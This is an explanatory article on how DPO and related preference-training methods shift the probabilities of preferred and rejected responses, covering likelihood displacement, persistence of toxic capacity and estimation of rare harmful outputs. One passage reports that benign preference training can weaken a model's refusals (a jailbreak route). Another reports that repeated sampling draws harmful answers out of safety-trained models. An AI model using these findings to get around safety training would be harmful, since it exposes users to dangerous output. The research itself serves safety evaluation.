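# What preference training does to the probability of the responses it pushes down

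## What does preference training change, and how is the change measured?

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, a program that continues text. The model has already learned to predict a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate example answers. Developers then take pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has judged one answer better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), appeared in 2023 and spread quickly among the makers of open models.

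Both methods work by changing probabilities, so the place to begin is with how a model assigns them.

### Tokens, responses and log-probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model turns the prompt and the text written so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. It multiplies this list by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives each token a positive probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to one.

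The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has probability 0.09.

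These products shrink quickly as answers get longer. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.37 has a total probability near $10^{-130}$, which is too small for the number formats models usually use. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The log-probability of the three-token answer is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11, or about −2.41, and the 300-token answer's is about −300. Log-probabilities are never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more likely response. A drop of 1 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7, and a drop of 10 divides it by about 22,000.

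The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6, another 0.3, and all remaining answers together 0.1. If training lowers the first to 0.4 and the second to 0.1, the combined probability of the remaining answers must rise to 0.5, whether or not that was intended.

For long responses, it is easier to track where the probability goes one token at a time, because any exact wording of a long response has a negligible share of the total to begin with. Small changes at each token can multiply into a large change for the whole response. For example, a 100-token response with a log-probability of −100 has a typical (geometric mean) token probability of 0.37. If the log-probability falls to −110, the whole response becomes 22,000 times less likely, but the typical token probability falls only from 0.37 to 0.33. The lost 0.04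 goes to other tokens at the same position, each of which leads to a different continuation.

### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage that trains a model to imitate example responses. Its loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is the negative log-probability of those responses, so training directly raises only their probability. Other responses lose probability only because the total is fixed. SFT data contain no examples of what to avoid. Razin and colleagues note that the example responses may come from a separate dataset or be the preferred responses from the same pairs that preference training will use next.

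Researchers usually keep two copies of the model produced by SFT. They continue training one and freeze the other as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which they measure every later change.

Classic RLHF then proceeds in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a numerical score $r(x,y)$. It learns from preference pairs under an assumption that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, namely that the chance of a judge picking one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

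$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Each pair has a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, and the reward model scores both. Equal scores imply a 50% chance that $y^+$ is preferred, and a score 2.5 higher for $y^+$ implies a chance of about 92%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this chance, averaged over the pairs.

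In the next step the language model generates responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to score well without moving too far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

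The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one draws responses from the new model and averages the log of the ratio between each response's probability under the new model and its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the term penalizes moving away from the reference model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives several reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model from exploiting errors in the reward score, preserves variety among its responses, and makes the optimization problem well-posed.

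This objective has an exact solution. With a little algebra it becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model. It gives each response a probability proportional to the response's reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible responses, makes the probabilities sum to one.

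Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and all other responses together 0.5, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, reweighting changes these probabilities to 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. At $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response has a probability above 0.999, because a lead of one unit of reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a threshold that depends on the rewards of all the other responses, so a response with a high reward can still lose probability if enough of the alternatives have higher rewards.

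### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The trick is to read the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which runs over every text the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred response. The Bradley–Terry formula needs nothing except this difference. Putting the trainable model in the place of $\pi^*$ yields the loss for a single pair:

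$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

The margin $m$ is the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the reference model, minus the rejected response's gain. Each response's gain multiplied by $\beta$ is its implicit reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that the implicit reward breaks down into a sum over tokens, so every token has a share of it even though the judge rated only the complete answer.

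Without the reference model in this formula, the loss could reward the model for responses that were already likely before training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Because the formula includes it, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, whichever response was more likely at first. The loss can therefore fall while the rejected response remains more likely. Suppose the preferred response starts 15 units of log-probability behind the rejected one and training produces a margin of 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.47, but the preferred response is still 10 units behind, so the model is still far more likely to write the rejected one.

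Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −100 and the rejected response −105, and after training the values are −110 and −140. The preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected one's by 35, so the margin is −10 − (−35) = 25. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the loss has dropped from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(2.5)$, or 0.08. This is a clear success by the measure that training optimizes, although the model is now 22,000 times less likely to produce the preferred response than before.

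Other outcomes would have brought exactly the same loss:

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (start) | −105 (start) | 0 | 0.69 |
| −75 | −105 | 25 | 0.08 |
| −90 | −120 | 25 | 0.08 |
| −110 | −140 | 25 | 0.08 |
| −200 | −230 | 25 | 0.08 |

The DPO loss constrains only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses. It has no term for either log-probability on its own or for any third response. Razin and colleagues show that the same is true of a family of other preference losses, and they call it likelihood displacement when the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss improves.

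The derivation began with a KL penalty on the entire distribution, which fixes the probability of every response at the exact optimum, but a finite set of pairs carries much less information. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. So the loss alone cannot distinguish a model that stays close to the reference on all responses from one that stays close only on those in the training data.

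The size of each training step also depends on the margin. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. In the example, the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.08. Training therefore pushes less hard on a pair once the margin is wide, regardless of how probable the two responses are by then. The two log-probabilities do not move by equal and opposite amounts, because both pushes act on the same parameters.

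### Where the responses come from, and what researchers record

Preference pairs can come from almost any source. The data are off-policy when people or other models wrote the responses, and on-policy when the model being trained has just sampled them. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert gives an off-policy example in which a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters supplies the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion supplies the rejected ones. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 drew on this approach. Lambert also reports that including some responses from the model being trained helps, because the pairs then compare tokens the model would actually use.

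The distinction matters for probabilities because a model was fairly likely to write its own samples, while a response from elsewhere may have been improbable from the start. It is also a matter of degree, because standard DPO uses a fixed dataset, and even pairs that the model sampled itself become less representative of its current output as its parameters change. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with online variants of DPO, which generate new pairs during training. Reinforcement learning methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several sampled answers to a prompt against one another, use fresh samples throughout.

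Developers still use DPO, though it is no longer central to the field. Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO or a close variant. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

Researchers track preference training by recording the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses at intervals, sometimes subtracting the reference model's values. Pipano and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. At successive checkpoints, they computed the preferred response's gain in log-probability over the reference model for every training pair. A negative gain means that the response has become less likely than it was before preference training. Some plots show the margin multiplied by $\beta$, which changes its scale but not its sign.

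In a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model that Lambert presents, the margin widens while the preferred response's log-probability drifts downward. A plot of the margin alone would not show this decline. Plotting the two log-probabilities separately would, but it still covers only two of the responses the model could write. To find out what has become more likely instead, researchers have to sample new responses from the trained model or compute the probabilities of particular alternatives. Razin and colleagues made this practical in some of their experiments by using single-token responses, for which one softmax gives the probability of every possible response before and after training.

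## How far does the rejected response fall, and is it removed from the model?

The RLHF objective sets a definite limit on how far a rejected response's probability should fall. If one response's reward is 1 lower than another's, its odds against the other at the optimum are lower than in the reference model by a factor of $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$, as seen earlier. This factor is always finite, so any response with nonzero probability in the reference model still has nonzero probability at the optimum.

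The KL penalty guarantees this. If a response now has a fraction $t$ of its reference probability, it contributes $t \log t$ to the penalty, weighted by that reference probability. The slope of $t \log t$ is $\log t + 1$, which goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. Giving a little probability back to a response that has lost almost all of it therefore lowers the penalty by more than it lowers the reward, however bad the response is. Pipano and colleagues show that, under a mild technical assumption, another penalty of the same general form can replace the KL divergence in the derivation of DPO only if its slope also goes to minus infinity at zero.

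The ideal margin depends on how much the judges agree. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the difference in reward between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a judge prefers the first. If 80% of judges prefer it, the odds are 4 to 1, the rewards differ by 1.39, and the ideal margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 13.9. At 99% agreement, the ideal margin is 46. DPO runs into trouble at full agreement, where the ideal margin is infinite.

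### Why DPO has no stopping point

Preference datasets often hold only one judgment per pair, so the observed preference rate for the chosen response is 1. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023) bases its criticism of DPO on this point. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a preference probability of 1 only if the difference in reward is infinite, and the optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

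True preferences are rarely so one-sided, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three independent judges will all pick it 51% of the time, and a dataset with only those three judgments will show no disagreement.

At every value of $\beta$, the loss for a single pair, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows and never reaches its lower limit of zero. It falls faster when $\beta$ is larger. To bring the loss down to 0.01, the margin must be 46 at $\beta = 0.1$ but only 4.6 at $\beta = 1$. Since developers stop training after a few passes over the data, $\beta$ affects how far apart the two responses end up.

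The margin can grow without limit only through the rejected response's log-probability, which has no floor. The preferred response's log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a response that starts at −100 can gain at most 100. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows formally that if the preferred response keeps any fixed probability above zero and the rejected response's probability goes to zero, the loss approaches its minimum regardless of the reference model. The argument also covers DPO variants that use other penalties. It relies on the same infinite slope at zero that keeps every response's probability above zero at the optimum of the full objective. In the paired loss, that slope means that pushing the rejected response lower always reduces the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) plots the loss against the two probabilities and likewise finds it lowest where the rejected response's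 probability is near zero, almost regardless of the preferred response's probability.

Classic RLHF starts from the same one-sided judgments, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think it is better protected against overfitting to them. A reward model would need infinite scores to fit unanimous judgments perfectly. In practice its scores stay finite, partly because developers regularize it, so the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. Stopping training early can partly replace it.

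Their own remedy is a loss called IPO, for identity preference optimization. It starts from a different objective, in which the model maximizes the plain probability that its response beats one from the source of the training data, minus the usual KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so unanimous judgments no longer imply an infinite reward. For a single pair, and with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty, the loss is proportional to

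$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO's loss is lowest at a target margin, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$, and the loss is the same at a margin of 8 as at a margin of 2. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 at every $\beta$, while IPO's gives it 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$.

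Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy models with three options and a consistent ranking among them. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on the top option at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO had not when the penalty was strong. They also warn that DPO drives the probability of any option that never wins to zero, and that such options are common in real data because most responses to a prompt appear once or not at all. They trained no language models, so their results show what minimizing the DPO loss does in the limit, but not how close ordinary training comes to that limit.

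*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the gap between the two responses but not how far either one moves. Training can reach a target margin of 5 by raising the preferred response by 2 and lowering the rejected one by 3, or by lowering them by 20 and 25 respectively.

### Why the rejected response falls faster than the preferred one rises

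An early attempt to explain the imbalance came from Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*. They write $x_1$ for the preferred response's probability divided by its reference probability, and $x_2$ for the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss then becomes

$$-\log\frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta},$$

and its slopes with respect to the two ratios satisfy

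$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}.$$

When the preferred response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, this fraction is one quarter, so the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response's ratio as to the preferred one's. The imbalance grows as training widens the gap between the two ratios. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model what to avoid more readily than what to write. *3D-Properties* (2024) derives a matching ratio and adds that the gradient on the preferred response shrinks as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

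The algebra is right, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion, and Feng and colleagues ran no experiments to test it. Their calculation assumes that training changes the two probabilities directly. Training actually changes the model's parameters, which affect the probabilities through logits. Measured in log-probabilities, the two pushes are equal and opposite. The slope with respect to a tiny probability is steep because a small absolute change in it is a large relative change. But a given change in logits moves a tiny probability very little in absolute terms, and the two effects cancel.

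A single-token example suggests a simpler reason why the rejected response falls further than the preferred one rises. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.6, the rejected token 0.3 and all others together 0.1, then raising the preferred token's logit by 1 and lowering the rejected token's by 1 changes the probabilities to 0.89, 0.06 and 0.05. The preferred token's log-probability rises by 0.39, while the rejected token's falls by 1.61. The logits changed by the same amount, but the preferred token was already likely and had little room to rise.

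The sizes of the changes depend heavily on the starting probabilities. If both tokens start at 0.01, the changes are +0.99 and −1.01, which are almost symmetrical. If the preferred token starts at 0.1 and the rejected one at 0.8, the preferred token rises by 1.41 and the rejected one falls by only 0.59. As training continues, every case becomes more like the first, because the preferred token approaches its maximum while the rejected token can keep falling. The example is limited because the preferred token can only gain probability, whereas in real models the preferred response often loses probability too.

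### How far it falls in practice

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained four models for five or six passes over preference data and measured the change in log-probability on held-out pairs. The changes for the rejected responses were as follows:

| Model | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −26.35 | −9.43 |
| Qwen-0.5B | −30.47 | −8.36 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −10.45 | −2.16 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.88 | −0.64 |

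A fall of 26.35 in log-probability makes a response nearly 300 billion times less likely, while a fall of 0.88 makes it only 2.4 times less likely. Model size cannot be the whole explanation, since the log-probability falls in the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by more than a factor of ten. IPO reduced the fall in every model, as its fixed target would suggest, but did not stop it. In Pythia-410M, DPO also lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses, by 11.90, so the margin grew only because the rejected responses fell further.

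These runs were short. A much longer one appears in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which follows GPT-2 Medium, an old and small model, through 1,000 passes over the same 100 pairs:

| Pass over the data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

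The average log-probability of the rejected responses fell by about 0.76 per pass up to the hundredth pass and about 0.11 per pass after that. This slowdown is expected, because the DPO gradient's weight shrinks as the margin widens. The fall continued throughout the run and totaled 178, which corresponds to a factor of about $10^{77}$ in probability. Useful models aren't trained for 1,000 passes on 100 examples, but the run showed no sign of a natural floor under DPO, which is consistent with what Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concluded.

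Mouiche and Bahi call one part of this process valley collapse. A rejected response is in a valley when the model already gives it a very low probability. They measure this mainly by the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and treat values below roughly 0.1 as a warning sign. Lowering the probability further does little to teach the preference, but DPO continues to do so, and the probabilities of the response and others near it fall disproportionately far.

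In DPO, the weight on each push depends only on the margin, not on whether the response is already in a valley. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses have both lost 40 units of log-probability. The margin is still zero, so training pushes the rejected response down as hard as it did on the first step, although the response is now $10^{17}$ times less likely. Mouiche and Bahi propose weakening the push as a response sinks into a valley. They link the collapse to the squeezing effect, in which the freed probability moves to the output that was already most likely.

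### Whether the ability is still there

All these figures are for exact wordings. Softmax probabilities never reach exactly zero, and a change in the probability of one wording is little evidence of what happens to the thousands of others that would express the same content. Researchers have looked inside the model to find out whether preference training removes an ability.

The best-known attempt is by Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, each with 4,096 neurons in the part they examined. Each of these neurons has two sets of weights. Its key vector determines which internal states activate it. When active, the neuron adds its value vector to the model's internal state, making some words more likely and others less. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize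 toxic comments from the model's internal state, then picked the 128 value vectors closest to the direction the classifier associated with toxicity. Many of these promoted insults and obscenities.

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed. Every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training, where 1 means an identical direction. The toxic value vectors were still present but were activated less strongly. Small shifts across the earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the model's internal state away from the regions where the toxic neurons become active. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the model's ability to produce toxic text as bypassed.

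Nearly unchanged weights are by themselves weak evidence that DPO left the source of the toxic behaviour intact, because changes just as small were enough to halve the toxicity score. Stronger evidence is that a small adjustment to the model's internals, with no new training, brought the score back up to 0.458. The model could not have returned to its old behaviour so easily if DPO had erased what the behaviour depended on.

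Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models and corrected part of the earlier explanation. They ran each original model with chosen neurons fixed at their average activity after DPO, to isolate what those neurons contribute. The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons. In each model, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO and the others contributed more, but the total contribution fell.

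Yang and colleagues then applied the same test to four much broader groups of neurons, including many that work against toxicity, and reproduced most or all of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 under DPO itself. So the original account, in which DPO silences a few neurons, does not hold up well in larger models. The value vectors did survive, as originally found, keeping a similarity of 0.99 in all four models.

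Both studies concern toxic language, which a model can avoid largely by choosing different words. They do not establish that a body of knowledge would survive in the same way, or show what would remain after a run as extreme as 1,000 passes. Limited evidence from further training also suggests that rejected behavior remains in the model. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that additional preference training on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, even of harmful requests absent from that data.

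### Why small probabilities still matter

If an ability survives training and is only unlikely to be expressed, it may still appear when the model is used heavily. Suppose that one answer in 100 to some kind of question shows an unwanted behaviour, and that training lowers the log-probability of the behaviour by 10. The rate falls to about one in 2.2 million, so the behaviour would still appear about 45 times in 100 million such questions. A fall of 26 would practically eliminate it, but the falls of that size in Pythia-410M were for particular responses, and a behaviour that can take many forms may decline far less. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the average toxicity of newly generated text fell only by about half.

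Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repetition can bring out. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests and five models whose developers had trained them for safety. For each request they first generated one answer greedily, which means always taking the most likely next token. They then drew 10,000 answers at random according to the model's own probabilities, and had another model judge which answers were harmful. The figures are the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

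| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With 10,000 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer, even if the model never gave one. Olmo-3-7B's figure is low, so the judge's error rate is probably well below that, at least for that model's answers, and judging errors probably do not explain the highest figures. The models had also gone through several kinds of training, so the results do not isolate the effect of preference training. But they show that a model can look safe on a single try and still have a measurable chance of giving a harmful answer to most requests.

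A researcher can compute the log-probability of one exact wording directly, however low it is. A behaviour covers too many wordings for that, and the simple alternative is to sample answers and count how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour's probability is much lower than one divided by the number of samples, the count is almost always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a count of zero does not show whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

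Angell and colleagues avoid this problem with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful output more often, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it one time in a million. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 50 will be that answer, each with a weight of $10^{-5}$. The estimate is therefore $50 \times 10^{-5} / 500 = 10^{-6}$, the correct value. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

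Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study that variation between requests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They compute the probability that each request in a test set brings out a given behaviour, and measure how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by roughly the same proportion each time the number of requests is multiplied by ten. If the worst request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000, the negative logarithm has fallen by one third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more drops of one third give 4.1, so the worst request in 100,000 should bring out the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

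When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to make forecasts of this kind for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases they tested. The method fits its line to only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so the result can depend on which requests the set includes. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers.

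Very small probabilities remain hard to estimate even in very simple models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that search for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A leading method that works on the model's internal states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually more accurate, but they advise that a safety audit may do better with the one that overestimates, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm.

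## Why does the preferred response often become less likely too?

In several of the runs described above, including those with GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, preference training lowered the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one. Razin and colleagues formally define likelihood displacement by comparing the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data before and after training. They apply the same test to single pairs.

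The fall is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, for example paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example responses that mean the opposite. Razin and colleagues count almost any such fall on mathematics problems as catastrophic, because few responses are correct. That seems too strong for worked solutions, since a model can word the same correct derivation in many ways.

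### The first explanations

Four groups reported between February and April 2024 that the preferred response can become less likely. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, in *Smaug*, blamed pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, also suspected similar responses, along with large numbers of training examples and models with too little capacity to fit them all. Rafailov and colleagues tied the decline in implicit rewards to the choice of reference model, which Razin and colleagues interpret as a reference to the SFT stage that produces that model. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, are better known for a remedy, adding an SFT term to the loss, and Razin and colleagues don't cite them for a cause.

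Later experiments showed that the preferred response's probability can fall even without long responses, a large dataset or an SFT stage. Some of these conditions still make a fall more likely, and the one about the reference model has a simple mathematical basis.

### What averaging alone implies

Suppose the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model. Their average gain in log-probability is then

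$$\mathbb{E}_{y^+\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

This is a KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty, so any change makes the average gain negative.

For example, if the reference model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training changes these to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the log-probabilities change by +0.34, −0.41 and −0.69. Weighted by how often the reference model produces each answer, the average change is −0.09. The average change is negative even though the most common answer became more likely, and no choice of new probabilities could make the average change positive.

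SFT on the preferred responses brings a model closer to this situation, because it trains the future reference model to produce responses like them. If the preferred responses come from some other distribution $p$, their average gain is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which cannot exceed the left-hand term. That term measures how far the preferred responses are from what the reference model would write anyway. Answers from a much stronger model may leave plenty of room to rise. On-policy pairs leave very little. If each preferred response is the better of two samples from the reference model, the term is at most $\log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.19, even when the judge is perfectly consistent. The typical preferred response could then become at most 21% more likely.

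The argument concerns the average over everything the reference model might write, so it applies best to held-out responses. On a finite training set, a model can memorize the preferred responses and make every one of them more likely by taking probability from responses it never saw. The argument also doesn't explain large falls, because a model that barely changed would satisfy the inequality too. A fall as large as Pythia-410M's, 11.90 in log-probability, must have a further cause, which has to do with how the effects of a training step spread through the model.

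### When the preferred response cannot fall

In the simplest case, DPO does what its users expect. Suppose each answer is a single token and training can adjust every token's logit separately. A small step raises the preferred token's logit by $s$ and lowers the rejected token's by $s$. The preferred token's log-probability then changes by approximately

$$s\,\big(1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)\big),$$

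which is never negative, because $\pi(y^+)$ is at most 1. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the change is $+0.7s$.

Real models compute each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's output vector, which is a row of the final matrix. Razin and colleagues prove that if training on one prompt adjusts only the output vectors and leaves the hidden embedding fixed, the formula is the same except that it is multiplied by the squared length of the hidden embedding. The preferred token's probability still cannot fall. In this setting, the upward push on the preferred token more than offsets the squeezing effect, so the squeezing effect cannot explain displacement.

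So the preferred response's probability can fall only through something that this setting leaves out. It can fall if the hidden embedding moves, if the responses contain several tokens that share parameters, or if the dataset contains other prompts.

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues tested the hidden embedding's role by removing the other two complications. They used 1,000 prompts, each asking whether the model would endorse a statement, and gave three models one pass of SFT on one-word answers such as Yes, Sure, No and Never. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on a single random prompt, with one token preferred over another. They repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens and kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, which left at least five per pair.

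The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two points in a run, averaged over runs. The last two columns compare the model at step 100 with the model before DPO. Language models treat "Yes", "yes" and "yes" after a space as separate tokens, so probability can move between them without changing the answer. A dash means the preferred token was among the three biggest gainers in at most one run.

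| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Preferred token by step 100 | Its other spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | – | +0.84 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | +0.71 | +0.22 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | +0.84 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – | +0.97 |
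| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | +0.86 | +0.01 |

In the most dramatic result, Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No. The probability of Yes rose by 0.53 on average in the first five steps and later fell to 0.03. The drop was benign because nearly all of the probability went to other spellings of the same word.

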